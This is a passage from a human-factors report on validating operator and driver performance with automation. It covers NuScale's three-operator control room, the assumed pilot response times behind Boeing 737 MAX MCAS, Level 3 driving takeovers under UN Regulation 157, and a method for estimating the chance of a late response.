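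These results show that three operators coped, but not how close they came to failing. Crews of six and crews of three both passed, and NuScale never tried a harder test or a smaller crew to find where performance breaks down. If crews of two had started missing tasks in the same scenarios, the success of the three-person crews would be easier to interpret.

The approved plan sometimes leaves two people in the control room. One of the three may be elsewhere on the site, and the shift may fall below three for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent. In every 2019 scenario, all three operators were in the room from the beginning. The NRC asked about this, and NuScale replied that operators would have ample time because the plant requires so little action from them. The NRC agreed, noting that a single operator could perform either important action. This is a reasonable argument, but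 it would have been easy to test by sending one operator out of the simulator before the fault.

Testers also have to decide how to handle the problems they find. NuScale sorted its findings into three priorities and had to resolve the most serious, those that could affect safety, before the NRC certified the design. In the 2018 validation, the NRC saw no design problem that led operators into a significant error, and NuScale did not change the division of work between people and automation. It revised the screens and procedures, and it updated the simulator before the 2019 test. That test therefore gave some evidence that the revisions had done no harm, although it covered only three scenarios.

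Even basic facts about such tests can be hard for outsiders to establish. The NRC reports that the 2018 validation lasted seven weeks and that its staff observed two of them. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that the twelve evaluated scenarios took eleven weeks.

### Can a few crews establish safety in rare accidents?

All six trials in the 2019 test succeeded, but six successes by well-prepared volunteers are far too few to establish a low failure rate. The 2018 validation was larger but had only three crews. An accident in which several safety systems fail might occur once in many thousands of years of operation, and the crew on duty might be tired, badly led or new to the plant. Test scenarios also cannot include accidents that nobody thought of.

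Defenders of validation can reply that it need not prove the design safe by itself. In NuScale's design, physical processes such as natural circulation cool the reactor in an accident without pumps or operators. The risk analysis then estimates what could still go wrong, and the simulator tests check whether crews can perform the few actions that remain. A mistake has to get through all of these layers before it does harm. On this view, simulator tests are meant to find design faults. Six trials cannot prove that a failure is rare, but they can reveal that an alarm is illegible or that two tasks conflict, and designers can then fix the problem.

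This is a good defence as long as the layers fail independently, but some of them share a source. NuScale used its task analysis to write procedures, design screens and choose the busiest scenarios. If the analysts overlooked a task, it could be missing from all three, and the test would not reveal the gap. The time limits came from the risk model, so a crew could meet a limit that was itself wrong. Random selection of events does not help, because the computer can only draw from the list the analysts gave it. Independent reviewers, experience from other industries and unscripted faults help more, because they can bring in something the analysts did not know.

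The physical layer depends on people too. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us …?* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a maintenance worker can disable passive cooling by leaving a valve in the wrong position or reinstalling a part incorrectly. A design that needs no action from the control room may still need a technician to have done correct work months earlier, and a validation of the control room will not test that work.

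### Changes after approval

The NRC approved the three-operator plan in May 2021 with conditions that limit it to what the evidence supports. It applies only to a plant where no design-basis event needs operator action and the two important actions are easy to recognise and can be done by one operator in the control room. The plant must keep the main features of the display. The crew must not direct refuelling or serve as the fire brigade, and someone else must handle calls to outside agencies in an emergency. If an owner changes any of these staffing assumptions, the effect on workload needs a new evaluation.

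During the review, NuScale was already planning 60-megawatt modules, and the NRC did not know whether the extra power would create new tasks for operators. It relied on the conditions to keep the approval from automatically covering a plant that needed more from its crew. For a later version of the plant, the US460, the NRC reviewed the subject again in a new edition of its *Human Factors Engineering*. NuScale also had to plan its testing again, in its *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024).

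The last two elements of NUREG-0711 come after the design is complete. Before a plant starts up, its owner has to inspect the finished control room and confirm that it matches the design the NRC certified. Then, for as long as the plant runs, the owner has to monitor how operators perform. Monitoring could reveal things that no simulator test can, such as whether operators still check the automation after five years in which it has hardly ever failed.

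### Newer rules, and guidance from 1983

In October 2024 the NRC proposed licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. As Dickerson and colleagues describe it, applicants would have to list the plant's safety functions and show what fulfils each one. That could be a person, an automated system, a passive feature or a physical property of the reactor, such as a nuclear reaction that slows down as the fuel gets hotter. Reviewers could use the list to decide how much review is needed, because it would show where safety depends on people. The approval of NuScale's small crew followed much the same logic, since the plant needs so little from its operators that fewer are acceptable.

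Under scaling, a reviewer who accepts the claim that a plant needs no human action will ask for less evidence about the operators, so that claim becomes much more important. Earlier work that Dickerson and colleagues discuss therefore recommends testing how well a design withstands human failure. For NuScale, that would mean testing what happens if the crew does nothing for an hour or does the wrong thing, as well as whether a good crew succeeds.

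Dickerson and colleagues, who all work at the NRC, also criticise its guidance on allocating functions. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for this step is a report from 1983. Designers of that period used lists of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. An influential list from 1951 gave people the advantage in recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. AI now matches or exceeds people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human, so a designer who follows such a list may assign work to operators because of an advantage they no longer have. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the old methods may suit any technology. They also found that many of the methods published since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive, so the NRC has no obvious replacement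 to adopt.

The gap is clearest for adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, for instance when the operator is overloaded. An earlier evaluation that Dickerson and colleagues cite found the NRC's guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, but inadequate for reviewing what triggers a change in the automation and how the operator's role changes with it. In the example of module 7, an adaptive system might take over the other eleven modules as soon as operator 2 fell behind, and return them when the workload dropped. Because the division of work would no longer be fixed, the analyst would need a version of each table row for every state of the automation. The analyst would also have to add a task for operator 2, who would need to keep track of which modules the system had returned.

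## The Boeing 737 MAX: abnormal scenarios and assumed pilot responses

An abnormal scenario is useful only if operators face what they would face in a real failure. Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would handle a malfunction of a new flight-control function on its 737 MAX. The simulator reproduced the malfunction, but not the sensor fault that could cause it or the alarms that fault would also set off. The fault, the alarms and the malfunction later occurred together on two passenger flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

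### How one sensor could keep pushing the nose down

The function was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

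MCAS countered the tendency by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, adjusting it with switches on the control wheel until the aircraft flies steadily without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevators.

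The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) retracted. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, events would run as follows:

1. The pilots retract the flaps after take-off, and MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down for nine or ten seconds.
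2. The column becomes heavier. A pilot presses the trim switches, which stops MCAS and brings the nose back up.
3. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, the reading is still high, so MCAS lowers the nose again.

In a genuine high-angle manoeuvre, the angle would soon fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to where it started. With a stuck sensor, the cycle could continue for the rest of the flight. The pilots could end it with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disables their own trim switches, so they then have to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

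### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that the FAA can decline. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs how Boeing assessed MCAS. Boeing did a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and rates each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how the manufacturer must use equipment, procedures and training to control the hazard. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. A major failure should be remote and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

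This rating depended on pilots responding promptly and correctly. Boeing concluded that they would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and could then return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. Boeing also expected them to recognise continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing made the same basic assumptions about flight-control failures on all its models, consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

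Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots repeat the assessment and kept the same hazard rating.

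But the cause changes what pilots experience. A false angle-of-attack reading also activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the airspeed and altitude readings, so the two pilots' instruments begin to show different values, which triggers alerts. None of this appeared in Boeing's simulator tests or in the stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

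The method was also partly circular. When Boeing rated the hazard, it assumed pilots would respond well, and the rating then determined how much Boeing had to do to help them respond. If that assumption was too optimistic, Boeing had to do less of the work that might have revealed the error.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities that the FAA convened after the accidents, found a further reason for the gap. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), explains that the certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on what has changed and what the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside that focus even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine the areas "affecting a change". It also found that nobody had singled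 out MCAS for extra human-factors scrutiny, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it. Information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

### What three crews did

A different crew flew the same aircraft on the flight before Lion Air 610. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds and they trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to stop the trim motor, turned them back to normal, and stopped the motor again when the problem returned almost at once. The crew went through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes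 and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand until they landed.

The sensors disagreed in the same way on Lion Air 610. The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. After MCAS had moved the stabiliser twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. They then retracted the flaps, and over the next six minutes MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew trimmed against it each time, but the last few corrections were too small.

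On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain partly corrected it. He fully countered the second movement, but not what remained of the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which would have been impossible with the motor cut out. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped.

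The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a safety argument for MCAS in which pilots had four seconds to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree in that time. On all three flights, the first movement ran its full nine or ten seconds, or about 2.5 degrees at that rate, before the crew trimmed against it.

The first crew found the right procedure and landed safely, but only after several cycles, and the captain then switched the motor back on. Boeing had assumed an immediate response when it chose the rating of "major", so the safe landing does not show that it was right about ordinary pilots. The Ethiopian crew apparently reached the cutout switches and still lost the aircraft. By then the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position.

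The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggests why that instruction might be hard to follow. The force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand rises with speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. Pilots who notice the fault and cut out the motor before restoring the trim can be left with a wheel that is very hard to turn, and may still be unable to correct the trim. The panel therefore wanted the procedure to stress using the electric switches first.

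The NTSB's review, which relied on preliminary accident reports, showed that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It did not establish how much of the difference came from the alarms and how much from training or experience, and the NTSB stressed when announcing its recommendations that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB had other reasons to suspect the alarms. Research links competing alerts to narrowed attention and late responses, and French investigators had found that the crew of Air France 447 could not connect a series of failure messages with the right procedure.

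### Where the four seconds came from

The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot who notices a malfunction has to wait before correcting it, to allow for the slower response of an ordinary pilot. Testers often assume one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. The FAA's circular on autopilots sets the reaction time at one to three seconds, depending on the phase of flight, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's review *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

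Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction to test pilots into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. They had to justify a recognition time only if it was under one second. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figures. It traced the three-second allowance to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft, had found that some took many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

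A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects nothing to go wrong. Having the test pilot wait three seconds before responding therefore accounts for slow reactions, but not for confusion or a wrong diagnosis.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affects airline pilots. They gave 18 pilots three emergencies from regular airline training, both in the familiar form and in a less predictable one. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. Practising a response evidently does not guarantee that a pilot will recognise when to use it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that even for expected events,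 the pilots took substantially longer to respond than the FAA's guidance assumes.

Another test of the MAX also used three seconds. Boeing had to show that pilots could control the aircraft when it was out of trim, which the rule defined as three seconds of stabiliser movement. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. The MCAS rate would have given 0.81 degrees. A full nine-second MCAS movement produces about 2.4 degrees, four times as much as Boeing demonstrated.

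A fixed delay makes tests repeatable and stops each manufacturer from choosing whatever number suits its design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed keeping a delay but basing it on evidence about the particular failure, gathered with all its alarms and in realistic conditions. Test pilots would wait that long before acting. GAMA also accepts standard times as a starting point, provided manufacturers check them with representative pilots. The check should look at the slowest responses as well as the average.

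### Building an abnormal scenario

The omissions in the MCAS tests suggest a procedure for building scenarios:

1. **Start from a cause.** Choose a component and decide how it fails. A sensor might stick, drift or go dead, and each of these needs its own scenario because the operator will see different signs.
2. **Follow the fault to everything the operator can see, hear or feel.** This includes effects that pass through systems nobody has changed. Note the order in which they appear.
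3. **Add workload and surprise.** Give the operator the tasks that would normally be under way, and do not reveal that this fault is coming.
4. **Include plausible wrong diagnoses.** For each one, work out what the operator would do next and how the system would respond. Let the scenario continue after a mistake.

The table applies the second and fourth steps to a sensor that sticks at a high reading during take-off. The possible misreadings are illustrations.

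| What the pilots notice, in order | Did Boeing's test include it? | What they might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's column shakes. | No | An approaching stall, which calls for lowering the nose |
| The two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagree. | No | A fault confined to the instruments |
| The trim wheel turns after they retract the flaps. | Yes | The speed trim system, which turns the same wheel in ordinary flight |
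| The column gets heavier and the nose drops. | Yes | A change in speed, which is hard to rule out while the airspeeds disagree |

In Boeing's test, the turning trim wheel was among the first signs of trouble, and the pilots had few other signs to distract them. In the full scenario, the pilots are already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments when the wheel starts to turn, so they may attribute its movement to the problem they think they have.

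To add workload, assessors could have the captain fly by hand out of a busy airport while a controller gives the crew a new heading. To create surprise, they could present the session as an evaluation of departure procedures and begin with several uneventful flights. They should give other crews a different fault, or none, so that using the cutout switches is not always the right response. Each repeat needs a new crew because the fault can surprise a crew only once.

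The scenario also has to last long enough. A pilot who trims the nose back up after the first movement has responded correctly, so a test that ended there would record a success. But the crew of Lion Air 610 did this more than 20 times before the plane crashed. Some crews might extend the flaps, see the trouble stop and think they have solved it until they retract the flaps again. Others might use the cutout switches too early, a mistake that will look harmless unless the simulator reproduces the real force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

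Assessors can record when the pilots first counter the stabilizer's movement, when they cut out the trim motor, how far out of trim the aircraft is at that moment, and whether they regain steady flight. These measures distinguish a crew that reacts quickly without understanding the fault from one that identifies it slowly but recovers.

A manufacturer cannot simulate every combination of causes, conditions and mistakes, so it must choose which to test. An obvious rule is to begin with failures where a wrong or late pilot response could destroy the aircraft. To apply that rule to MCAS, Boeing would have had to consider what would happen if pilots did not respond as assumed, before using the assumed response to lower the failure's hazard rating.

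### Recommendations, law and guidance

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. The first was to make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots on the MAX, taking into account every alarm that could accompany a failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. The second was to require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and the third was to alert foreign regulators. The fourth was to develop sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and the fifth was to require manufacturers to use them. The last two were to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that would show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require airliners to have these tools.

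The FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX. Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and lowers the nose only once each time the angle gets too high. These changes make the aircraft less dependent on pilots diagnosing a problem quickly, and are a more reliable fix than training pilots to do so.

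The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 prohibits the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Those assumptions must reflect the scientific consensus and be supported by test data, analysis or another form of technical validation. However, the prohibition takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review, and the Act lets the FAA decide which regulations are necessary. The Act also requires safety assessments of significant design changes to consider realistic response times and effects on the whole aircraft.

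The FAA has since amended its general rule on aircraft systems. The old text required "warning information" that enabled the crew to take appropriate action. The new text, which GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) quotes, requires information that enables them to act "in a timely manner". It also explicitly requires indications to be designed to minimise errors that could create further hazards. This is an improvement, but the rule does not specify how a manufacturer should establish that pilots will act in time.

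The NTSB's fourth recommendation concerned that method. In May 2023, GAMA reported that there was not yet any guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment, and it called on industry to develop a methodology. In December 2025, the association still listed the FAA's autopilot circular, with its one-to-three-second reaction times, among the existing guidance. It has published two nonbinding reports to help provide this guidance, one on predicting pilots' errors and one on choosing pilots for tests. Manufacturers' employees wrote both under a chairman from Boeing.

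### Predicting errors before a test

Predictive error analysis lets designers look for likely mistakes before they have anything to test. GAMA's version starts with a task analysis, like the one for module 7 in the nuclear control room. For each action, the analysts consider whether the pilot might omit it, do it too early, too late or in the wrong direction, use the wrong control, or misread the information. They describe what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected the error, and rate how severe that would be. Then they add the safeguards and rate the severity again.

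If the task is to restore the trim with the electric switches and then cut out the motor, a plausible error is to use the cutout switches too early. Without safeguards, the aircraft stays trimmed nose-down and the trim wheel may be too stiff to turn, which could be catastrophic. The analysts next look for a safeguard that blocks the error, helps the crew notice and undo it, or lets them manage its effects. Undoing this error means switching the motor back on, which also reactivates MCAS. Turning the wheel by hand counts as a safeguard only if pilots can do it in the time available without exceptional strength. The analysts would find this weakness before anyone flew the aircraft if they knew how stiff the wheel could get.

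The method does not usually estimate how often pilots will make an error, because there is no validated way to do so. An error during normal operation is acceptable if its consequences, with safeguards, are no worse than "major". If the consequences are still worse than that after every practicable safeguard, the manufacturer may still argue that the design makes the error too unlikely to expect in service. That argument depends on expert judgement about pilots, and such judgement was wrong on the MAX.

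There is also no fixed limit for errors that pilots make while responding to a failure. GAMA reasons that no single limit would fit because the failure itself already has some level of severity. The MCAS case is therefore left to the manufacturer's judgement and the general rule on minimising errors. The guide also recommends considering one error at a time. This simplifies the work, but using the cutout switches too early would be assessed separately from switching the motor back on afterwards.

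Even so, the analysis can find mistakes that a simulator test would miss. Some mistakes are too rare to appear among a few crews, and a test designed to provoke a particular mistake may alert the pilots to it. Simulator tests can also reveal mistakes that the analysts did not think of, which they can add to the analysis.

### Choosing the pilots

The 2020 Act also required the FAA to ensure that operational evaluations of new airliners use pilots of varying experience from the airlines expected to fly them. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) sets out how to select pilots. For certification tests, it suggests airline and other operational pilots as the first choice and the manufacturer's development test pilots as the last. Early in development, it suggests nearly the reverse, because test pilots are good at finding faults in an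 unfinished design. It also says that anyone who helped develop the design, the scenarios or the test plan should not be a test subject.

The guide recommends three to five crews, and more than three when the design is especially new or complex. The crews should include pilots with close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000, as well as captains and first officers. Where practicable, they should come from at least two or three different geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. The two pilots in a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences between company procedures are not mistaken for problems with the design.

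Like NuScale's test crews, a group of this size can reveal problems but not rule them out. Even if one crew in five would misdiagnose a fault, there is a 33 percent chance that five crews would all get it right (0.8^5). Recruiting more airline pilots is expensive, and GAMA warns that putting the same pilots through repeated failures can tire them, damage their confidence or teach them habits that are wrong for the aircraft they normally fly. When a test focuses on one pilot's response, the other seat can go to a "confederate", a pilot who knows the script and helps keep the scenario on course. The confederate must not steer the other pilot towards the answer.

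Participants also need enough training on the aircraft that assessors can attribute a mistake to its design, but a course that dwells on one failure lets them anticipate it in the test. GAMA asks manufacturers to avoid such emphasis and to agree the training with the regulator. The training should also resemble what airline pilots will actually receive. Before the first accident, the manual that Boeing supplied to 737 MAX pilots did not explain MCAS, so a test with pilots who had studied the function would have overstated how quickly airline crews could identify the fault.

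## Taking over from an automated car: how much time is enough

Aviation guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond to a malfunction, but no studies supported that figure. Researchers have timed car drivers in many experiments, and the results suggest that no single figure would suit them either.

The experiments concern conditionally automated cars, which are Level 3 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 2 driver has to watch the road even while the car steers and brakes, whereas a Level 3 driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car alerts her. Assessors therefore have to compare the time she needs to take over with the warning time the car provides.

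### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, a form of Level 3 driving. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

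When the system needs the driver, events run as follows:

1. The car issues a "transition demand", a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It switches off any entertainment on its own screens and keeps driving.
2. Within 4 seconds it makes the warning more insistent, which has to include something the driver can feel.
3. If she has not taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and comes to a stop.

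After requesting a takeover, the car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to respond before it begins to stop by itself. The driver may still reach the danger sooner than that. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it must make the request more than 500 metres ahead unless it slows down first. For an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. But after a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin to stop immediately.

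The car remains responsible for driving during the handover. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver.

The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. It also looks for signs that she can respond, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not found at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns her, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. At these limits, a driver who passed out just after a check could be unconscious for 55 seconds before the car began to stop (30 seconds before the warning, 15 seconds of warning and 10 seconds after the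 transition demand).

To complete the handover, the driver must grip the wheel and the car must confirm that she is attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive. She can also take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The check detects where she is looking, but she can pass it without having looked in a mirror or understood why she needs to take over.

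### Which cars offer it

Few drivers have ever had a Level 3 car. Only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda had Level 3 models on the road in 2025, all with limited availability, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*. Heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's at up to 95 km/h. When Mercedes began selling its system in the United States, drivers could use it only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in daytime and in heavy traffic, according to Fortune (2024).

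In January 2026, Mercedes suspended the only system in the United States that let private drivers take their eyes off the road, Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW decided to drop its €6,000 option when it updated the 7 Series in April, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. That leaves Honda as the only one of the three that may still offer Level 3 driving in late 2026.

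### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking, typically when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 percent. Other researchers measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel, so two studies can report different takeover times for identical behaviour.

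An analysis of 520 cases from the literature found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In another analysis, 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' takeovers happened in real cars, but much of the research uses simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that the two can differ substantially.

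Researchers have listed 23 factors that affect takeover time. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. In another, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds and older ones 4.3, although the first experiment had found no significant effect of age. Takeover times usually have a long tail, so an average is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take.

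The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the point where the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Many experiments use 7 seconds, which some researchers consider too short. The studies that the review compares recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets exceeded their takeover time by 6.0 seconds. Most of the recommended time therefore comes after the driver has started to steer or brake.

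Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In one of the studies, the mean takeover time was 2.1 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds, 3.0 seconds when they had 7, and 3.5 seconds when they had 11. An assessor who timed drivers after a short warning and assumed they would respond as fast after a long one would overestimate the spare time.

### A quick takeover can be a bad one

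Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a simulator. Each had practised taking over twice in easy conditions. In the test, the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h while the driver spent about six minutes reading text scrolling down a side screen. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car 8 seconds ahead, and the system asked the driver to take over.

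Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. The driver could see both in the mirror at first, but 3 seconds after the request the nearer one was in her blind spot. The text had disappeared 2 seconds before the request, so she had about 5 seconds to see that car and judge its speed. She could avoid a crash by stopping behind the obstacle, letting both cars pass before changing lanes, or moving into the gap between them.

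Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 collided with something, most of them with the first of the two fast cars rather than the obstacle. A test that recorded only whether drivers acted before reaching the obstacle would probably have counted most of these collisions as successful takeovers. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed a great deal, then changed lanes after the second car, and 22 merged between the two cars.

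Immediately after the drive, participants marked on a diagram which vehicles they had seen at the moment of the request and whether each was faster or slower than their own. Drivers who had avoided a collision scored higher. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and hitting a car may have raised some drivers' scores by reminding them where it was. Still, the difference fits the pattern of the crashes, which suggests that many drivers moved left without knowing what was there.

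The 44 percent crash rate does not predict the crash rate on real roads, because the researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers into groups of similar size in an earlier study. This helped them compare drivers who crashed with those who did not. They also excluded five participants for technical problems or improper takeovers, such as swerving into the emergency lane, losing control or failing to respond. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of individual differences, but a safety assessor would have to count a driver who never responded as a failure. If all five were failures, the failure rate would be 47 percent.

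The researchers had also tested participants' memory, attention and coordination. Their best model correctly predicted whether a driver would succeed in 71 percent of cases, and spatial memory was its most important factor. Predicting success for everyone would have been right in 56 percent. The improvement is too small to justify using such tests to decide who may use a Level 3 car, and carmakers do not screen their customers as nuclear plants screen their operators.

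Drivers put their hands back on the wheel well before they understand the traffic around them. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a harder distracting task did not make drivers slower to take the wheel but made them drive worse afterwards. In another, practical training helped drivers take over faster but did not improve where they looked. An assessor who recorded only how soon drivers touched the wheel would have missed the harm in the first experiment and overrated the training in the second.

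Stable driving comes later still, and researchers do not agree on how to recognise it. Liang and colleagues counted 38 measures of how well a takeover went, including lane position, sideways acceleration, workload and closeness to a collision. These measures can conflict. A driver who brakes abruptly stays far from the obstacle and scores well on closeness to a collision, but frightens her passengers. An assessor should therefore record when at least four events happen for each driver: when she touches the controls, when she has looked at the relevant traffic, when she first deliberately steers or brakes, and when the car is again moving steadily and clear of danger.

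In the simulator, the obstacle was 244 metres away when the request came. A car at 110 km/h needs 117 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it could have kept its speed for 4 seconds after the request and still stopped gently. A car that met Regulation 157 would have to be able to stop before the obstacle by itself, so it should have stopped in its lane if the driver had kept reading. A driver who took over at once and swerved left could have caused a crash that the automation would have avoided.

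### Calculating the chance of a late response

Sherry and Bashatah propose a way to calculate whether operators have enough time. The time required is the sum of three parts:

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{machine}}$$

Detection covers noticing the problem and deciding what to do, reaction is the time taken to act, and the last part is the machine's own response, such as braking. The time required differs from one occasion to the next, even for the same operator, and so does the time available. Assessors should therefore compare the two distributions and count how often the first exceeds the second:

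$$P(\text{late}) = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}})$$

Sherry and Bashatah suggest that regulators approve a system for a given hazard only if fewer than 0.1 percent of responses would be late. They give no derivation for that limit.

In an invented example, the time drivers take to notice, decide and act has a median of 3 seconds and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithms of the times form a bell curve. That curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of drivers need between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds. The times themselves have a mean of 3.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, close to what researchers measured in the young drivers who had been reading.

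Suppose the obstacle is 10 seconds away. If the car could stop instantly, 0.8 percent of drivers would respond too late. But if braking takes the last 4 seconds, drivers have only 6 seconds to respond, and about 8 percent would be too late. Drivers need 3.4 seconds on average, so someone who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that 6 seconds was plenty.

The spread matters as much as the median. In the last column of the table, the median is still 3 seconds, but the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.7.

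| Time left for the driver to respond | Late responses, standard deviation 0.5 | Late responses, standard deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 8.3% | 16% |
| 8 seconds | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 14 seconds | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The greater spread raises the mean response time only from 3.4 to 3.8 seconds, but it makes responses longer than 10 seconds five times as common. To keep late responses to 0.1 percent, drivers would need 26 seconds instead of 14.

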